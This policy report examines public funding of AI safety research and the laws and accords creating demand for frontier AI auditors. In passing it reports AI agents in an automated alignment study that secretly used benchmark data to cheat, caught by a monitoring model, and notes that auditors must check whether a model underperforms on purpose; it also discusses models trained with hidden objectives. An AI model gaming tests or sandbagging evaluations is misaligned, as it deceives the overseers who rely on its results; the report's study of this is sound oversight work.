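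Jacob and Lefgren's result is a reason to favour newcomers, because well-known applicants, such as the professors in CIFAR's first round, can more easily find other funders. AI researchers can also leave for a developer that pays several times as much as a university, an option that is less common in medicine. A grant that keeps a researcher in public research can have a large effect even if her publication count hardly changes.

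Goolsbee's argument needs more adjustment. Companies set the pay of AI researchers and spend billions of dollars on it, so a public programme of $20–40 million is more likely to fail to recruit good people than to raise the going rate noticeably. Computing also takes a large share of many AI budgets, and a small buyer can rent more of it without raising the price. The wage effect could be much larger among the few people with long experience of safety research, because donors plan to triple their spending in a year and the supply of experienced supervisors can't grow that fast.

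The supply of researchers to a single topic is much more flexible than the supply to a profession, because machine-learning researchers can switch to interpretability far faster than universities can train new researchers. Goolsbee would count their departure from other projects as a loss, but a funder that wants to change what researchers study is paying for that move. It is a loss only if their earlier work was equally valuable. A government that thinks companies already overinvest in making models more capable might even regard some crowding out of that work as a benefit.

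The results on defence spending are the least likely to carry over. A developer doesn't gain a customer when the government pays for better tests of concealed errors, and its own research budget is already far larger than any of these programmes. If public safety research did lead companies to spend more, Azoulay and colleagues' evidence on diseases that the grants weren't meant to address suggests that some of the extra work would be in other areas, quite possibly including capabilities.

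Babina and colleagues' findings on openness seem more relevant, even though they come mostly from outside computer science. An AI company that funds a professor can keep the benefits to itself without a patent. It can ask to review her papers before publication, limit what she says about its models, or hire her. When public grants for work on a model's faults disappear, researchers may move to a neighbouring topic that a company will fund, and a count of papers or of safety researchers would show little change.

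## Evidence from AI on who funds safety research and what gets studied

Most of the evidence about AI safety research comes from counting papers. Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 2% to 12%, depending on the definition of safety and the initial set of papers. Researchers have also traced who writes and funds AI papers, but none of these studies isolates the effect of public funding on AI safety research.

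### How much AI research is about safety

The best-known count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* described safety as a tiny share of AI research, which Semafor put at 2%. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety's share was still about 2% because other AI research also grew.

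ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict whether an article was about safety. They used the rules' combined predictions to train a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI articles in their database. ETO's definition of safety research is deliberately broad, covering work on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real-world conditions. A study of whether a tumour detector still works on a new brand of scanner would count as safety research.

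*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defines safety research much more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva checked a sample with a second model, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 on which papers to consider, but only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. The exact share is uncertain, but an error of this kind is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise.

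Silva's narrower definition gives a higher share than ETO's partly because Silva divides by papers at leading conferences, while ETO divides by all AI research, including routine applications in minor journals. The years covered matter even more, because 85% of Silva's safety papers appeared in 2024 or 2025. From 2020 to 2023, Silva's share was just under 1%.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

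| Count | What counts | Out of | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Reliability in real use, including robustness, explainability and bias | All AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Silva | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Ten leading conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Silva, with AI ethics added | The same, plus harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy | Ten leading conferences | 2025 | 12.4% |
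| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability before and after release | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |

A ministry can make safety research look neglected or thriving by choosing which row to cite. A funder that wants to measure its own effect should choose a definition before it awards any money and keep to it. Even then, a rising count is weak evidence that the funding had an effect. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, just after NSF announced its first safety grants, but eleven new projects could not have produced 420 extra papers so quickly. The rise also followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave far more researchers a reason to study language models and to describe their work as safety.

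### What safety researchers study

Nearly three-quarters of Silva's safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about AI control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The true number of papers on these last four subjects is higher, because Silva gave each paper a single main subject and left out preprints and company reports, where much of the work on control appears.

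Safety papers also rarely focus on auditing. Silva found 13 that were mainly about auditing or outside evaluation, compared with 178 of 4,226 papers on AI ethics. Anyone designing a course for AI auditors will probably find more published methods in ethics research than in safety research.

Silva argues that the field defines catastrophe in a way that leaves out harm to Black people. Only eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named a Black community. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions usually place social bias under ethics. Filters for toxic language are a more telling example. Research shows that they harm speakers of African American English, and although the filters are a safety measure, researchers framed and published this work as ethics. A solicitation that invites only "AI safety" proposals could miss this kind of fault.

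For a funder, the most useful counts show what developers leave out. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They also considered which subjects the companies would have reason to take up later. Three subjects had few or no papers and poor prospects:

- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, much as NIST did for TrojAI
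- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact
- safety by design, including formal proofs of the kind that ARIA has funded

This comes close to a list of research that is worth more to society than to any one developer, but such lists go out of date quickly. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they built another model organism, though the company supposedly had little reason to do so. They trained a model with a concealed aim and had other teams look for it.

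Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but a count of papers can't separate these causes. They searched for particular words in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed papers that used different words. Companies may also study such problems without publishing the results.

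### Who writes and pays for AI research

Companies' role in AI research was growing long before ChatGPT. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reported that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Companies' research was less varied than universities' and concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. This doesn't prove that companies narrowed the field, since deep learning was also outperforming the alternatives and would have attracted academics anyway.

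Author lists don't show when a professor takes a company's money but has no co-author from a company. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, therefore looked for funders named in the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 AI conference papers. From 2018 to 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged funding from a company, while 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit funders. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. These figures understate companies' role because their employees rarely thank an employer for their salaries. But they show that most outside funding for AI research, measured by number of papers, still came from public bodies and charities. The study does not separate public from nonprofit funding or report figures for safety research.

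Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined how funding relates to researchers' use of AI in 104,226 papers that cite an AI model, comparing papers from the same year and field. Publicly funded papers were 5 percentage points more likely than papers with no identified funder to rely on an open model, meaning one with downloadable parameters. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to do so than papers without such credits. Donated hardware and time on shared supercomputers were associated with slightly more use of open models.

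One plausible reason is that researchers can spend a company's credits only on its own platform, but can run any model they choose on a donated chip. This matters for safety research because tracing a model's internal computations requires access to its parameters. But among papers with full information on authors' countries, the difference for credits shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. Researchers who already wanted to study closed models may also be the ones who apply for credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan present all these results as associations, not as effects of the funding.

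### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A funder that pays for progress on safety needs a way to recognise it, and many popular benchmarks are poor at this. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected language models' scores on ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics and reading. They reduced these to one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. For chat models, this one score captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether ranking the models by capability gave the same order as ranking them by safety. The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

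ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks (assuming no ties). If five models have the same order in both rankings except that two neighbours swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

| Benchmark | Intended use | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Testing knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
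| TruthfulQA | Testing resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Testing whether answers suit people's preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Testing for bias in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Testing for power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Testing for repetition of the user's opinion | −66.8% |

On every benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. A developer can do this with TruthfulQA just by training a larger model.

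One reply is that a property, such as accuracy about drug doses, can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. This is true, but it only weakly supports public funding, since developers will probably make such improvements anyway. Another reply is that a benchmark may track capability across many models and still show whether a new method makes a particular model safer. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

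The criticism is least fair to research on supervising stronger models. Researchers use QuALITY because its questions are hard for a supervisor who hasn't read the full text, which lets them test whether a method such as debate helps that supervisor reach the right answer. The model's unaided score was never meant to measure safety. In the sample of 26 chat models, the companies that trained the most capable ones probably also spent the most on safety training, so some of the correlation may reflect real safety work. Newer models could show a different pattern.

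Even so, the method offers a sharper version of NSF's rule against safety gains that are only a by-product of better performance. A solicitation could ask applicants to estimate

extra safety = ΔS − β × ΔC,

where ΔS is the gain on the safety benchmark, ΔC is the gain in the capability score, and β is how much the safety score usually rises with each unit of capability. Suppose a method raises a truthfulness score by 10 points and capability by 4 units, and β is 2. Capability alone would predict a gain of 8 points, so only 2 points are extra. Reviewers could check this figure instead of relying on a proposal's wording.

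A funder shouldn't simply require benchmarks with a low correlation, because a meaningless benchmark would have one too. This requirement also makes no sense for theory, which may have no benchmark for years. It works best for applied projects whose researchers promise a measurable improvement.

### Is money the limit?

More money would have funded more projects in at least one programme. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted teams for the Alignment Project, although it hasn't said how many it would have supported with a larger budget. A larger grant wouldn't help much with research that needs data or model access that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders can't study how deployed models affect people without usage records, which companies rarely share. University teams also lack access to the parameters of the best closed models.

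Skilled people may be becoming less of a limit for one kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, wrote training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. For each benchmark, the agents' score was

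share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A rise from 40% to 85% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the results of three to five benchmarks for each fault, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose their own methods. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

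The comparison with human researchers is weaker than it looks. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs about 150 times and keep the best result. The geometric mean also lowered the score of any human idea that failed on even one benchmark. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the second figure is an average. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' result, since Claude's best method beat it by only 20%. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

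Anthropic lists further limits. The ten faults are narrow, and some real faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 recorded sessions, for example by secretly using benchmark data. Anthropic caught these attempts with another copy of Claude, so subtler cheating could have escaped notice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the model that performed well.

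A good result on small models may not hold for commercial ones. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents almost solved a research problem about using a weak model to train a stronger one, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Results at that scale were better in the August study, where agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

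Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips. A university could afford that, but it couldn't have run the test on an unreleased Opus 4.8, which was the most informative part of the study. If faults with good benchmarks become this cheap to correct, developers will have little need for grants to correct them. Public money would then be better spent on new tests, particularly hidden ones like those NIST kept for TrojAI, and on finding faults that no benchmark yet covers. Anthropic likewise suggests that the main obstacle in alignment research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

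### A study that would measure the effect of a grant

The Alignment Project offers a good chance to find out what a safety grant changes. Its 60 funded teams and the 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing all passed the same first screening, and AISI gave all of them help with their full proposals. The main outcome should be the share of each team leader's research that concerns alignment, in the three years before the call opened and the three years after the awards. Then

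effect = (change among funded teams) − (change among unfunded teams).

If that share rises from 20% to 55% among the winners and from 20% to 40% among the others, the effect of the grant is the 15-percentage-point difference between the two increases, rather than the winners' full 35-point increase.

AISI's panel presumably scored the winners higher, so the winning teams may have been more committed to alignment from the start. The evaluators would need those scores to compare teams of similar quality. They should also hire people to classify each paper by its methods and results, with the acknowledgements and any mention of alignment removed, so that relabelled work doesn't count as a change of subject. Other outcomes worth recording are students trained, software that others use, and whether team members leave to work for an AI developer.

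With only 101 teams, the study could detect only a large effect. To have an 80% chance of finding one, the true effect would have to be about

2.8 × s × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57s,

where s is the standard deviation of the change from team to team. If s is 30 percentage points, that means an effect of 17 points, and the study would miss a true effect of 15 about three times in ten. Comparing only teams near the cut-off, as Jacob and Lefgren did with NIH applicants, would be fairer but might leave 15 on each side. The effect would then have to be about 30 points.

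Some of the losing teams will find other money, as rejected NIH applicants probably did, so the evaluators should record every team's other funding. The study also wouldn't isolate the effect of public money, because companies and charities paid for part of the Alignment Project. It would miss any effect the call had on the hundreds of applicants who spent time thinking about alignment but didn't reach the shortlist.

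A future programme could measure the effect of funding more reliably by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers consider equally good. The British Academy began doing this for its small research grants in 2022. Detecting an effect of 9 percentage points, with the same variation between teams, would take about 175 funded and 175 unfunded teams. No safety programme so far has been that large, so AISI, CIFAR and other funders would have to agree on which outcomes to measure and pool their results.

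## The laws and agreements that create demand for AI auditors

Illinois is the only US state that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and its law covers perhaps 5 to 15 companies. Other measures regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, rely on voluntary promises, or apply to more ordinary software such as hiring tools.

| Measure | Who faces a check | What the examiner checks | Who may do it | Start |
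|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring software | Differences in how often groups pass | Auditors with no stake in the software | July 2023 |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether internal controls work | An external auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | The two companies, voluntarily | Safety work as it happens | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Pledged September 2026 |
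| EU AI Act | Makers of some high-risk systems | Compliance with the act before sale | Notified bodies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with rules on safety frameworks and reporting | A competent, independent third party | January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody has to take part | Risks of AI systems | Organisations the state designates | Criteria due by January 2028 |
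| California, AB 1405 | Nobody has to take part | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors only | January 2029 |

### The audit duty in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois took much of its text from those two states' laws, but neither of them requires an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

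The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a safety framework, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The audit also covers the company's public reports on new models and its regular reports to the state on the risks of models it uses internally.

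Each company writes its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets almost no minimum standards for them. If a framework promises two days of tests on whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that the company spent two days on them, but the law doesn't require more. The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking this takes more technical judgement, because an auditor can hardly tell whether a claim about a model's safety is misleading without understanding the tests behind it.

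Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists as subcontractors. The state requires no licence or exam, and no official vets the auditor in advance. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing stops an auditor from taking a job at the company the week after signing the report.

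*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger safeguards: standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an official body to oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business if audits were required, but financial auditing already has similar safeguards.

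Auditors in Illinois can see everything reasonably necessary for their task, although the developer may make them read it on site and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted version, so the people enforcing the law may not see the most sensitive findings.

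The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An audit that takes 500 days of work at $2,000 a day would cost $1 million, the same as the maximum first fine. A company that depends on the trust of business customers would probably still comply, but a much deeper audit could cost more than even the $3 million fine.

The duty may also not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules if those rules require equivalent audits. A firm that hires specialists in 2027 risks having no work for them, since either change could reduce demand.

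### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits, but neither law requires a developer to hire anyone.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one, and the bill's author described the scheme as voluntary in a California State Senate press release. An earlier version gave developers an incentive to participate. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that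 follows one of the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

The change means victims no longer have to rebut a certificate that the developer paid for, but it also removes much of the developer's reason to buy one. Developers may still want audits as evidence of care to show a jury or an insurer, which probably creates some demand, though much less than a legal presumption would have.

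AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must be registered. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must describe their methods and list any certificates they hold, and each audit team must collectively have the skills for the job. But applicants don't have to pass a test, and the state must say publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers will therefore be able to find auditors in the registry, but it won't show them which auditors are good. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which may remove an auditor that has broken the rules. The law doesn't require the state to publish these reports.

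California's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor can't examine systems it helped to build. A person who had a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months can't join the audit team, and team members can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version lets them negotiate for one as soon as the audit ends, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

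Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically satisfy the registry's main requirements on independence, competence and reporting. The profession has long experience with those rules but developed them mainly for financial work. Small specialist firms may also struggle with the cost. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $100,000–200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a five-person nonprofit could not.

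The first Illinois audits will start a year before California's registry has to open. Once the registry opens, an auditor in San Francisco may need to register even for an Illinois audit, because developers will probably use one safety framework to comply with both states' laws.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums it up as telling the companies to police themselves.

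The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside examiner and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on the outside examiner, which requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. A company could claim to have met this requirement without an audit, by hiring an evaluator to run one set of tests. The clause sets no qualifications for the examiner and doesn't say how often the assessment should be repeated.

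Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. They would therefore write the criteria for their own examinations. According to the accord, the government might later turn these promises into law. The accord probably adds little demand for auditors beyond Illinois's, since most of the signatories will need an auditor in 2028 anyway and could use the same one for both.

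Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further by accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match it.

An embedded evaluator can see decisions as the company makes them, while an annual auditor mostly reconstructs them from records. This matters because, as Brundage and colleagues note, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. But evaluators who work in a company's office for months may lose some independence. US bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would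 reduce this risk, though each would need time to learn how a new company works.

### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act assigns some checks to notified bodies, organisations that a member state authorises to check products against EU law before sale. In 2026, legislators delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

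The EU AI Act requires an outside assessment for only some of the uses it classes as high-risk, which limits the work it creates for auditors. Companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own compliance. Notified bodies, the organizations that carry out the outside assessments, mainly examine AI in products that already need an outside check, and biometric systems whose makers haven't fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

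The qualifications are stricter than in Illinois. A notified body must be independent of the maker and its competitors, can't have helped design or sell the system, and must have enough technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. A national authority checks all this before the body starts work. The maker normally chooses its notified body, so a lenient one could attract more customers.

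Strict entry rules can also leave too few examiners. After the EU tightened its law on medical devices in 2017, many of the notified bodies that assess devices had to qualify again, and manufacturers faced long queues. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines by several years, partly because there were too few notified bodies to handle the applications. Governments that want AI checks to start on time need to have enough auditors ready before the checks become mandatory.

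The European Commission's AI Office supervises frontier models, so notified bodies won't examine the models themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but it exempts developers that look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A shortage of trained evaluators would therefore weaken this safeguard.

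### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias in the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the software. The auditor mainly calculates, for each sex and ethnic group,

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (selection rate of the most-selected group).

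If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city doesn't set a minimum. Its rules exclude auditors who helped to develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but don't require auditors to have any qualifications.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software's score outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no special weight, and outsiders can't check. Nearly all the published audits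 reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results kept them private.

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it looked at, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

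The incentives made low compliance predictable. The city relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know the employer is using. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and can accumulate daily, but only if the city finds the violation. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

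Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. From January 2027, large frontier developers must identify themselves to the state, which will publish the list so that anyone can check whether a listed company has posted its audit. Illinois also uses computing and revenue thresholds to decide which companies the law covers, which leaves less to a company's discretion than New York's test of how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. But the state still has to read the reports and notice when one is poor, which takes some of the expertise that New York's enforcers lacked. The city's experience is also a warning for anyone planning to train auditors. If New York had trained several hundred people to audit hiring software in 2022, few would have found work under the law.

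### How many auditors frontier developers will need

No regulator seems to have published an estimate of how many auditors frontier developers will need. What follows is original arithmetic based on assumptions, not a published forecast:

auditors = (firms covered × person-days per audit) / working days per auditor per year.

The central case assumes eight firms. Five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) almost certainly meet Illinois's thresholds, and companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia may also meet them. It also assumes that each audit takes ten people ten weeks, or 500 person-days, and that an auditor has 200 days a year for this work after holidays, training and administration. That requires 8 × 500 / 200 = 20 full-time auditors. The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions.

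| Assumption changed | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 20 |
| 5 firms | 13 |
| 15 firms | 38 |
| 100 person-days per audit | 4 |
| 3,000 person-days per audit | 120 |
| 220 working days | 18 |
| 160 working days | 25 |
| All three at their lowest demand | 2 |
| All three at their highest demand | about 280 |

The amount of work for auditors depends far more on the depth of each audit than on anything else. Checking documents against the law's requirements could take four people five weeks, or 100 person-days. Rerunning safety tests and interviewing staff could take a team of 25 about six months, or 3,000 person-days. Illinois's law seems to allow an audit close to the document check.

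The number of firms is uncertain too, because Illinois's law counts the computing used to train the original model as well as any later fine-tuning. On a broad reading, a large bank that fine-tuned someone else's huge open model could qualify as a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but if courts or officials read the law that way, there could be well over 15 audits a year.

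More auditors would also be needed if all eight companies wanted their audits in the same three months. Each auditor would then have only about 50 working days for them, and the central case would need 80 people instead of 20. Embedding five evaluators at each company would take another 40 people, twice the 20 needed for annual audits in the central case.

Existing evaluators are not much larger than this. AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, each had a few dozen employees at most. These organisations have enough staff to supply 20 auditors, but AISI's staff work for the British government and don't sell audits, and METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. If auditing firms hired 120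 people from such organisations, very few would be left to develop the tests that auditors need.

People with general auditing skills are much easier to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million accountants and auditors in 2024. If only a quarter of the work requires someone who understands frontier models, five specialists would be enough in the central case, and 30 would be enough even for the 3,000-day audits. A government could train that many with a few small courses if it could find people with the right technical background. It would need a mass programme for frontier audits only if the law covered far more companies.

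Such a small market also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. If four firms shared eight developers equally, each would have two clients, and a firm that lost one after a critical report would lose half its income from this work. Illinois's and California's bans on financial interests don't prevent this, because both states let auditors accept ordinary fees. Large accounting firms could survive losing a client more easily, but they may hope to sell other services to the same companies.

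## What AI auditors must be able to do and how they are certified

Auditing a frontier developer takes a team, because very few people know enough about language models, computer security, law and audit practice to do it alone. Current certificates mostly test knowledge of AI governance and audit procedure, and none of the best-known ones seems to require candidates to test a model.

### One audit from start to finish

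A developer's safety framework might promise to test each new model for hacking ability, hold back any model that scores above a set limit, and apply the same rules to models that only its own staff use. An audit along the lines that Brundage and colleagues recommend could go as follows.

The lead auditor first agrees the scope of the audit. She needs enough law to know what the developer must do, and enough technical knowledge to turn a promise into something her team can check. The team can check a promise of "two weeks of testing by people outside the product team", but "appropriate safeguards" is too vague. She also asks for a list of every model the developer runs, because a public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The team writes down its tests and pass marks before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust them later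 to suit a conclusion.

Negotiating access takes security expertise. The auditors want logs, records of past decisions, and permission to test the model with its safeguards switched off, to see how much harm it could do if they failed. The developer wants to protect its trade secrets and may insist that the auditors use monitored laptops or work in its offices. The auditors need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train the model to pass. They can plant distinctive strings of text in the questions and check later whether a model has learned them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

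Evaluation engineers then repeat some of the developer's tests and add their own. Suppose the developer reports that the model solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises, and it solves 20 of the auditors' 100 similar ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so the gap of 8 percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be luck. If the model solves 45 exercises once the engineers give it better tools, the developer's test was probably too weak. The engineers also have to consider whether the model is underperforming on purpose, which may mean examining its internal activity. And they must confirm that customers get the same model, with the same filters and tools.

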